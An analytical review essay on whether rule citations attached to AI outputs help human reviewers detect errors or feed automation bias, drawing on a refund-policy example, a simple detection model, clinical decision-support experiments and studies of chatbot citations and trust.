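# Do citations to rules help human reviewers catch AI errors or deepen automation bias?

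## What a rule citation claims and how error detection is measured

A rule citation is a reference to a statute, regulation, precedent, guideline or policy clause, given as the basis for an AI system's output. Language models attach these citations to draft legal briefs, medical advice and judgments about whether a post breaks a platform's rules. A reviewer is the person who must accept, correct or reject the output before it takes effect, and who is supposed to catch its mistakes. It isn't obvious whether a citation makes those mistakes easier or harder to catch.

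Ideally, a citation shows the reviewer where to check. Someone who doubts a refund decision can open one clause instead of reading the whole refund policy. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation attached to AI advice improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their example, if an AI system reports only that a maze has a path to the exit, the person must either solve the maze or take the answer on faith, whereas a drawn path is quick to trace. Among the earlier experiments they reviewed, they found five in which the explanation allowed verification, and those five were also the only clear cases of people and AI together outperforming either alone. A clause number seems closer to the drawn path than to the bare answer.

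The worry is that reviewers take a rule citation as a sign that they don't need to check. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list citations, assertive phrasing and a confident tone among the ways language models mimic experts and so seem more certain and authoritative. The same reviewer can open some citations and accept others unchecked, so the dispute is largely about how often each happens.

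### Automation bias and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Mosier and colleagues define it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as cited in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong automated advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something that the automated aid did not point out.

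Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, measured both how often people miss events that an aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty undergraduates worked through simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched a map and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges were on the same screen and the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid could be wrong. Over all 100 events, the aided group still gave more correct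 responses (88.67 against 83.68), so an aid can improve average performance while making people worse at the cases where it fails.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* later documented the same two errors among users of prescribing software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions as well.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI output. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Fok and Weld dislike this second definition because it judges people by the outcome. If an AI system is right 99.999% of the time and an unsure person defers to it, Fok and Weld don't consider that choice inappropriate even when the system errs. They would rather ask whether deferring was the better strategy given what the person could expect.

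That objection is strong for predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, because nothing available at the time would have settled the question. It is weaker for a misdescribed clause, because the reviewer could have read the clause. Grading by outcome is therefore reasonable for studies of citations, though a reviewer who accepts an error has not necessarily been careless. Someone with two hundred refunds to review may have had good reason not to open the policy each time.

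### The rule, the facts and the application

Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to draft refund decisions, which an employee must approve or reject. A customer who bought a kettle on 3 March asks for a refund on 13 April because it has stopped working. The assistant recommends refusal and cites clause 4.3 of the shop's policy, under which customers must request refunds within 30 days of purchase. But clause 9.1, several pages later, gives customers a year to return defective goods.

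The refusal rests on three separate claims:

- The rule: customers must request refunds within 30 days.
- The facts: this customer waited 41 days.
- The application: clause 4.3 governs this request, so the request came too late.

The rule citation only helps the reviewer check the rule. An evidence citation points to the passage or record said to establish a fact, which here would be a link to the receipt. There is no source to open for checking whether the rule applies, so the reviewer has to compare the clause with the facts and decide whether it covers them.

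*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,414 legal tasks, makes the same distinctions by classifying AI mistakes as errors of authority, doctrine or application to the facts. Inventing a statute is an error of authority, ignoring an exception is an error of doctrine, and matching the facts to the wrong element of a rule is an error of application. The benchmark's checklist items on application were relevant to more than 89% of the tasks, so a rule citation could not fully settle those tasks.

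Experiments that show reviewers quotations from a case file test evidence citations, so their results may not apply to rule citations. A quotation from a trustworthy record can settle a question of fact more or less by itself, whereas an accurate quotation of a rule often doesn't determine the decision.

### Five faults and the checks that expose them

The refund example can go wrong in five ways, and a different kind of check reveals each one. The last row is the case described above, and the other rows are variations on it.

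| Fault | How it would look in the refund case | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule does not exist | Section 4 of the policy ends at clause 4.2 | Looking the clause up |
| The rule is out of date | The shop extended the 30 days to 60 in January | Looking it up in the current policy |
| The rule has different content | Clause 4.3 limits exchanges, not refunds | Reading the clause |
| The rule does not apply | Clause 4.3 covers online orders, and the customer bought the kettle in the shop | Judging the clause against the facts |
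| The rule has an omitted exception | Clause 9.1 allows a year for defective goods | Searching the policy independently |

A fabricated citation refers to a source that does not exist, while a misgrounded citation refers to a real source that does not support the statement attached to it. Fabrication gets most of the publicity and is also the fault that software handles best. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) attributes a decline in fabricated legal citations to database lookups, retrieval and self-correcting AI agents.

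A reviewer who checks only that a cited rule exists will miss most faulty citations. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen language models answered legal questions and produced 5,140 citations to numbered legal norms. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real norm that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a norm that did not exist. An existence check would therefore have missed about 97% of the faulty citations. Accuracy ranged from 90.3% for the best model to 23.1% for the worst, and the weakest models produced a disproportionate share of the invented norms.

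Reading the cited text catches more errors, but a careful reader can still miss that a rule is out of date. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an early test of commercial legal research tools, includes an answer in which Westlaw's AI tool presented a three-judge panel's holding as the position of the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. The court's larger en banc bench had overruled that panel. A lawyer who opened the panel's decision would have found the holding there, and would have discovered the problem only by checking the case's later history. Similarly, an employee with an old printout of the refund policy would find clause 4.3 exactly as the assistant described it.

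Automated checkers also catch some citation errors more easily than others. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs, using categories drawn from real court filings. Their best AI agent reliably caught non-existent cases and mismatched case names but had more trouble with wrong page references, misquotations and misrepresented content.

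The omitted exception is a different problem, because nothing in the output points to clause 9.1. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, makes this point about legal drafting. A lawyer can check a fabricated case against a database, but can discover a missing authority only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do. (Williams calls the missing authority an "error of omission" by the AI system, but here the term covers only the reviewer's mistakes.) Fok and Weld note that a path drawn through a maze wall is clearly invalid, but doesn't prove that the maze has no solution. Similarly, checking clause 4.3 can show that the refusal is wrong but can't establish that it is right. A citation might even make the exception harder to find, if a reviewer who has confirmed everything on the screen feels finished.

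### When citations raise the detection rate

The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers reject or correct. The checking rate is the share of cited outputs for which the reviewer opens or reads what is cited. A simple model connects them. Let *c* be the checking rate, *d* the detection rate when the reviewer has checked the citation, and *b* the detection rate when the reviewer has seen the citation but not checked it. With citations, the overall detection rate is then

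*c·d* + (1 − *c*)*·b*

Call the detection rate without any citations *u*. Citations help when the expression above exceeds *u*. Rewriting it as *b* + *c*(*d* − *b*) and solving for *c* gives the break-even checking rate, provided that *d* is larger than *b*:

(*u* − *b*) / (*d* − *b*)

In an invented example, reviewers catch 40% of wrong refund decisions when they see no citation (*u* = 0.40), 30% when they see one and don't open it (*b* = 0.30), and 80% when they open it (*d* = 0.80). The break-even rate is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. Compared with showing no citations, detection falls to 35% if reviewers open one citation in ten and rises to 55% if they open half.

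Whether citations help depends largely on the gap between *u* and *b*. A reviewer without a citation may search the policy. If seeing a clause number stops that search, *b* drops below *u*, which is how the model represents automation bias. If *b* were as low as 0.20 in the example, reviewers would have to open a third of all citations to catch as many errors as they would without them. If *b* is no lower than *u*, citations can't reduce detection as long as checking helps at all. Unaided participants noticed about 97% of Skitka's silent events and aided participants about 59%, which suggests how wide such a gap can get. However, that aid cited nothing, so the figures are at best an analogy.

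The value of *d* depends on the fault. It may be high when the cited clause has different content, but low when the fault is an omitted exception. Suppose *d* is 0.35 for omitted exceptions and the other numbers are unchanged. Even if reviewers opened every citation, they would detect only 35% of these faults, compared with 40% when they had no citations. Citations could therefore help reviewers catch some faults and hinder them with others, so an experiment's overall result will depend on which faults the researchers planted.

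Error detection also depends on how thoroughly the reviewer checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI system as the reviewer, which caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the defective drafts when allowed 0, 1, 3 and 9 lookups. Nine lookups were enough to find every planted defect in that test, but someone looking for an unknown exception in a long policy has no such guarantee. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with human reviewers, in which the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

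*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, uses a similar model. In it, a candidate either has the skill to do the human part of a task or falls back on a low-effort strategy, such as sending the AI's answer unchanged, and the overall pass rate is a weighted average of the same form.

Estimating the model's terms from ordinary usage records can be misleading. The reviewers who open citations may be more careful, or may open them only when a decision already looks odd. Comparing their detection rate with everyone else's would then attribute differences between people or cases to the citations. It is cleaner to assign reviewers at random to see citations or not and compare the two groups' overall detection rates. The checking rate on wrong outputs then helps explain the difference.

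### Why wrongly rejected outputs count

A reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. For this reason a study has to report how often reviewers reject correct outputs as well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, and signal detection theory supplies the standard way to combine the two rates. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject and *F* the share of correct outputs that they reject. Then

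sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into the matching position on a standard normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well reviewers tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion measures how much evidence of a problem they demand before rejecting, and a lower value means readier rejection.

In another invented example, 100 of 1,000 refund recommendations are wrong. Without citations, reviewers reject 40 of the wrong ones and 90 of the 900 correct ones. With citations, they reject 60 and 225, so they catch 20 more errors but also reject 135 more correct recommendations. The detection rate rises from 40% to 60%, but sensitivity falls from 1.03 to 0.93 and the criterion falls from 0.77 to 0.21. The reviewers have become more willing to reject any recommendation and slightly worse at telling wrong ones from correct ones.

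*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with AI overseers. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke one, and they were always shown a review that exposed the breach. The researchers varied the detail in an accompanying account of prior checking, recognizing that it could make an overseer either less careful or more suspicious. Error detection stayed between 99% and 100% throughout, but in the most susceptible model, wrongful rejection of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed. The detection rate alone would have shown no effect. Because the overseers were not people and the accounts were not rule citations, we can infer little about the size of any effect on human reviewers, but measuring only detection would also miss any wrongful rejections they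 make.

Rule citations can also cause wrongful rejections, because the assistant may recommend the right outcome but cite the wrong clause. An employee who diligently checks the clause, sees that it is irrelevant and rejects the recommendation has overturned a correct decision. Fok and Weld call such a recommendation "right for the wrong reason", and Zhou and colleagues observed legal AI agents reaching right answers by wrong reasoning. A study therefore has to specify whether a "wrong output" means a wrong recommendation or a wrong citation, because the same rejection can count as a success under one definition and a failure under the other.

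Studies define "hit" and "false alarm" differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "hit rate" for the acceptance of correct advice and "false alarm rate" for the acceptance of incorrect advice, counting only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI system. Chen and colleagues count the rejection of an error as a hit. A high false alarm rate therefore indicates over-reliance in *Beyond AI advice* and excessive suspicion in Chen and colleagues' study.

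### Trust is not a detection rate

Many studies ask people how much they trust an AI system, which takes far less work than planting errors and counting how many people catch. But trust ratings don't measure error detection. Williams, following the older literature on automation, separates trust, an attitude towards a tool, from reliance, the behaviour of acting on its output. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it.

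People's stated trust in an aid can differ widely from how much they rely on it. In a questionnaire afterwards, Skitka's participants estimated that the monitoring aid had given correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. That underestimate would suggest they were wary of the aid, yet they had followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

If people rate an answer as more trustworthy when it comes with a clause number, their ratings show how they perceive citations. They may catch more errors if they also open the clause, or fewer if they don't. Their added trust may even be justified, if cited answers are more often correct. To learn whether citations raise or lower the detection rate, researchers have to give reviewers some outputs known to be wrong and others known to be right, and record what the reviewers do with each.

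## Clinicians given wrong advice by decision-support systems

In many experiments, medical researchers have given clinicians computer advice, some of it wrong, and recorded what the clinicians decided. The advice usually came without a rule citation, so the experiments mainly show how often trained people follow wrong advice they could have checked. In several experiments the advice came with an explanation, and in at least one recent experiment it came with citations to medical literature.

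### The mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from a purported AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide on next steps. The system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

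The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right:

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist gave two or three correct ratings on average, and a very experienced one gave five or six. The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced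 and 1.2 for the very experienced.

*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the 10 correct suggestions at the start served to establish the system's credibility. A radiologist who carefully compared each one with the image would have learned that the comparison rarely changed anything, and so had a reason to compare less carefully next time. Seven in ten of the later suggestions were also correct. The average reading time fell as the experiment went on, though practice alone could explain that. Every participant began with the same 10 correct suggestions, so we can't tell how much they contributed. A reviewer of refund decisions could develop the same habit if an assistant's first 50 citations all turned out to be accurate.

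No group read the mammograms without the system, so the table compares good advice with bad advice but doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with none. They had what they needed to reject the wrong suggestions, since the image was on the screen and they routinely use the BI-RADS scale. The interface also showed its results as a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image, which they could turn off. In the terms of the refund example, the radiologists had the rule and the facts, and the error was in applying the rule.

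### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Other researchers have also tested clinicians without advice, and their results suggest that wrong advice is often worse than none. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI annotations. Some annotations marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected these readers better than it protected the mammography readers, but nine people are too few to be sure.

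*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* reports a similar pattern for the choice of antidepressants. Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 for accuracy without a recommendation and 0.299 with a wrong one. Correct recommendations raised the score only to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement on having none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, includes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice also pushed accuracy below the baseline in that study, but correct advice helped greatly.

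Those are mostly errors of commission, but clinicians make errors of omission too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers a later study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI system missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers fixated less often on these cases and looked at them for less time, so they may have missed some cancers because they searched less rather than because they misjudged what they saw. If reviewers of cited decisions behave similarly, they are most likely to miss an exception that the AI system doesn't cite.

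These findings do not show that decision support does more harm than good. *Augmentation or erosion?* also reviews MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading.

### Time pressure and anchoring

One measure of the harm is the rate of negative consultations, in which a clinician changes a correct judgment because of wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of about 7% among 28 pathology experts. It cites a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues that found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields, and a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera that found erroneous decision support raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgment by 26%.

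The pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimates in view. In each round they did half of the patches under a time limit. The time limit did not make negative consultations more frequent, but when they occurred, the experts' estimates ended up further from the truth. The experts also relied more on the AI system under the time limit.

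Rosbach and colleagues were interested in anchoring as well, which is the tendency to give too much weight to a piece of information one has been shown, whether or not it is accurate. A standard measure is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice they receive. A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved 10 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.5. If the first estimate was correct, the pathologist has taken on half of the system's error. Rosbach and colleagues cite research showing that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, and that general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI system moved about 54% of the way. In their own experiment, which used a related statistical model, the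 AI estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's first estimate. It counted for more under time pressure and for less among more experienced experts.

This kind of anchoring matters most for quantities. A reviewer setting a penalty or a compensation payment could move part of the way towards a wrong figure, which isn't possible when the only choice is to approve or refuse a refund. The time-pressure result seems easier to apply to reviewers who are given citations. Checking a citation takes time, and the pathology experts had no source to open, so a deadline could plausibly affect these reviewers even more.

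### Wrong advice from language models

In the experiments on images, the advice was a category, a mark or a number, whereas a language model gives its advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomized trial of what happens when that prose contains errors. Its 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan with 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), specifies that graders who didn't know which group a physician was in would use a scoring guide designed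 to detect uncritical acceptance of wrong information.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was larger for first-choice diagnoses, which were correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

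These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on someone who reads it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only three of the six cases contained errors and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all. If the scores average all six cases and the harm fell only on the three flawed ones, the loss on those was about 28 points. However, this trial also lacked a group that worked without AI, so the 14 points measure the difference between good and bad advice. The training clearly didn't make the physicians immune to bad advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had it.

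Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, found a much more favourable result with advice that was mostly good. Fifty US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered four multiple-choice questions, received help from GPT-4 after each answer and could then change it. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. The trial randomized only which patient the physicians saw. All of them received the AI help, so the improvement is measured against their own first answers, and some of it might have come from thinking again.

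Physicians in the trial were willing to change their minds, which is useful only when the advice is right. On the first question, only 12% initially chose the correct option of sending the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days. Many switched after seeing GPT-4's prepared answer, which favoured the emergency department. When Goh and colleagues repeated the question with ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead. Physicians who followed that advice would have given the same wrong answer that most had chosen at first.

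### Whether explanations expose the error

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized study, published in 2023, that used a deliberately biased model to test whether clinicians are less likely to follow wrong advice when they can see what it is based on. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians from 13 US states judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. They assessed two cases without AI and six with it, three of which came with predictions from a systematically biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

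One of the biased models predicted the patient's age but was presented to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. Its explanation highlighted collar bones, ribs and vertebrae, which are irrelevant to whether the lungs are infected, so a clinician who looked at the highlighting had good reason to distrust the prediction.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and biased predictions with explanations lowered it by 9.1 points. The explanations recovered about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which isn't statistically significant. Even the top of the interval is well below the 11.3 points lost. A modest benefit is still possible, so the study is better evidence that this kind of explanation is an inadequate safeguard than that it has no effect.

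The reason the explanations failed is less clear. Clinicians may not have looked at them, or may not have known what the colours meant. Sarah Jabbour, a researcher quoted by the University of Michigan, said better tools are needed to communicate a model's reasons in a way clinicians can understand. A model can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. Highlighted collar bones show that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, but the patient could still have pneumonia.

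Two other studies found little added effect from simple explanations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. AI suggestions shifted their prescriptions significantly, but listing the patient features behind a suggestion didn't increase its influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't correlate with whether the explanations had influenced them, which is another reason not to rely on ratings. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a visual explanation raised it only to 88.5%. Neither result is much evidence about whether explanations help people reject wrong advice.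 Liu and colleagues conclude in their review of medical education that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Written reasoning may work better than highlighting. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with one of four kinds of support:

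- no AI help
- a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Only the group with step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than the group without help, by 12.2 percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

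Their figures for wrong diagnoses support that conclusion only weakly. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a single diagnosis alone. Part of the overall gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after one statistical adjustment for the correctness of the advice. It disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, though this also removed many of the cases where AI support mattered most.

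The ranked list did worst. Radiologists matched its top diagnosis in 80.0% of the cases in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. This is surprising because a list of alternatives is supposed to discourage people from settling on one answer too early. The comparison isn't exact, since the formats erred on different cases. Seeing five diagnoses, each with an explanation, may have suggested to radiologists that someone had already considered the alternatives. Several cited clauses could give reviewers the same impression.

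Explanations can at least affect whether people check the evidence. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, participants interpreted chest X-rays in 24 trials, six of which included wrong advice that the researchers had made plausible enough to need checking. As the title indicates, explanations that people could verify against the image supported that checking. This result is closer to a measure of how often people check than of how often they catch errors, and the mammography readers show that a clinician can have the image in view and still follow the wrong suggestion.

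### Advice that cites guidelines and medical literature

In a survey at the end of their trial, Goh and colleagues found that physicians wanted chatbots to give evidence-based citations for their recommendations, and some had already used ChatGPT to ask what the current guidelines said. Developers can meet this demand with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant documents and supplies them to the language model before it answers. *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology* (2026) expresses a common view when it credits systems that retrieve guideline text with "more transparent and verifiable outputs", but clinicians may not check those outputs even when they can.

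*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) warns that busy professionals may not have time to find the part of a cited document that supports a claim, and cites earlier research suggesting that readers often take the presence of a citation as proof. It proposes giving them the supporting passage word for word. However, its experiments measure how well language models produce such quotations, using automated checks and other models as judges, so they don't show what clinicians would do with the quotations.

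Other researchers measure whether clinicians follow guidelines. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed 50.5% of the relevant guideline recommendations on their own and 70.0% after reviewing AI recommendations. Most of the improvement came from adding tests, treatments and referrals they had left out, and they often filtered the AI suggestions instead of adopting them all. This suggests that AI recommendations can help physicians correct errors of omission. Guideline adherence doesn't measure how well physicians detect AI errors, though, because a physician can score well by accepting good advice without checking it.

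*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the question of rule citations. The researchers built CORA, which answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources and rated whether each source supported that answer. Physicians were instructed to judge this regardless of whether they thought CORA's answer was correct. They could then keep or change their own answer.

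Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and physicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions (about 3%). But the physician was right at first and CORA wrong in only 48 decisions, and in 17 of those (35%) the physician abandoned the correct answer. The overall rate of harmful changes can therefore be low because the system seldom errs, even if physicians often follow it when it does.

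Physicians' behaviour differed sharply according to how they had rated the sources:

| Situation | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The right-hand column shows that physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer when they found that its sources didn't support it. But they also didn't accept about two-thirds of the correct answers whose sources didn't seem to support them, like the employee who overturns a correct refund decision because the assistant cited the wrong clause.

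Relying on supportive sources was reasonable. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of those where a majority found at least one source supportive, compared with 65.8% of the rest. These percentages imply 24 wrong answers, of which rejecting every answer without a supportive source would have caught 13 and missed 11. The sources helped even less when the physician had also started out wrong. The reported counts imply that none of the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first ended with the correct answer.

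The difference between 92.0% and 34.8% can't be read as the effect of a citation, because Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign whether sources looked supportive. Wrong answers with seemingly supportive sources were probably more plausible, and physicians might have resisted them less even without sources. Physicians already inclined to accept CORA's answer may also have read its sources more generously, despite the instructions. The groups are also small, and the confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%.

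The physicians also never saw CORA's answers without citations, so there is no estimate of how many errors they would have caught without them. The study required them to judge every source, so they checked far more often than they would on a busy ward. It is therefore most useful for estimating *d*, the detection rate after checking, in the previous section's model. Among physicians who already had the right answer, that rate was about 65%. This is well short of complete detection even under favourable conditions, though the rate may differ for guidelines alone, since CORA's sources also included textbooks and case reports.

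None of these experiments isolates the effect of a rule citation, because none showed clinicians the same answers both with and without a guideline reference.

For now, the explanation studies provide some indirect evidence. They show that clinicians can overlook a visible sign of error, which suggests they may also miss errors that they could find only by opening and reading a reference. Step-by-step reasoning is also a fair comparison for the part of an AI output that applies a rule to the facts. But a heatmap only shows which parts of an image influenced a model, whereas a guideline is written for clinicians and can directly contradict the advice, for example by setting a maximum dose lower than the dose the AI system recommends. We can't infer from the heatmap studies how often clinicians would catch such an error.

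## Chatbot answers with real, false and random sources

Several chatbot experiments compare answers with citations to answers without them, a comparison missing from the medical studies. The researchers also controlled whether the citations led to a page that settled the question, a page about something else, or nothing. However, most participants were members of the public recruited online, with no duty to review anything. Most of the citations were also evidence citations, in the form of web links supporting facts, so the results apply only partly to rule citations.

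### Citations that looked the same until someone checked

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a website where 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their choice. Participants saw answers cut to at most three sentences and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no citations, one or five. Some of those who saw citations got valid ones, taken from the top Google results for the answer, and others got random ones, taken from the results for earlier participants' questions.

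Answers without a citation received an average trust rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant.

The abstract also says that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". If so, a citation can make people trust an answer it has nothing to do with. The regression table in the supplement supports this less clearly than the abstract suggests. A valid citation adds 0.394 points compared with no citation, and making the citation random takes away 0.268, so a random citation adds a net 0.126 points.

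The table gives standard errors for those two coefficients but not for their sum. Based on the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, the standard error of the sum should be about 0.10. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.32, which includes zero.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the regression treats a participant's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people. Someone who rates the first answer generously is likely to rate the tenth generously too. A standard correction multiplies the variance of an estimate by

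1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of ratings per person and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If *ρ* were 0.3, the variance would be 3.7 times as large and the standard errors would nearly double. The effect of a valid citation would then still be significant, though only just, and the difference between valid and random citations would not be.

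The size of the effect also depends on the adjustments for age, education, politics and other characteristics. The adjusted coefficients imply that cited answers of both kinds scored about 0.28 points higher than uncited ones, but the unadjusted averages differ by 0.41. Using the unadjusted averages and the same gap between valid and random citations, the net effect of a random citation would be about 0.26 points, twice the adjusted figure. Either effect is small relative to the ratings' standard deviation of more than two points.

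The study's design suggests another way to read these numbers. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants saw the web address only if they hovered over it. Ding and colleagues counted hovering as checking, and participants did it for 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.77%). For the rest, a random citation looked the same as a valid one, so participants had no reason to trust it less.

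The few participants who hovered over citations seem unlikely to account for the whole 0.268-point gap in average ratings between answers with valid and random citations. Hovering would have had to lower the ratings of the affected answers by about 2.7 points, but answers whose random citations participants had checked still averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. Participants might also have become warier after finding an irrelevant address, but Ding and colleagues found no significant drop in later ratings. Much of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups.

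The claim about random citations is probably right for people who don't check them, because they can't know that a citation is random, but it doesn't seem to hold for people who do check. Answers with checked random citations scored slightly below answers with no citation (7.55 against 7.73, *p* = 0.38). This comparison is weak evidence, because people may have hovered over a citation when they already doubted the answer.

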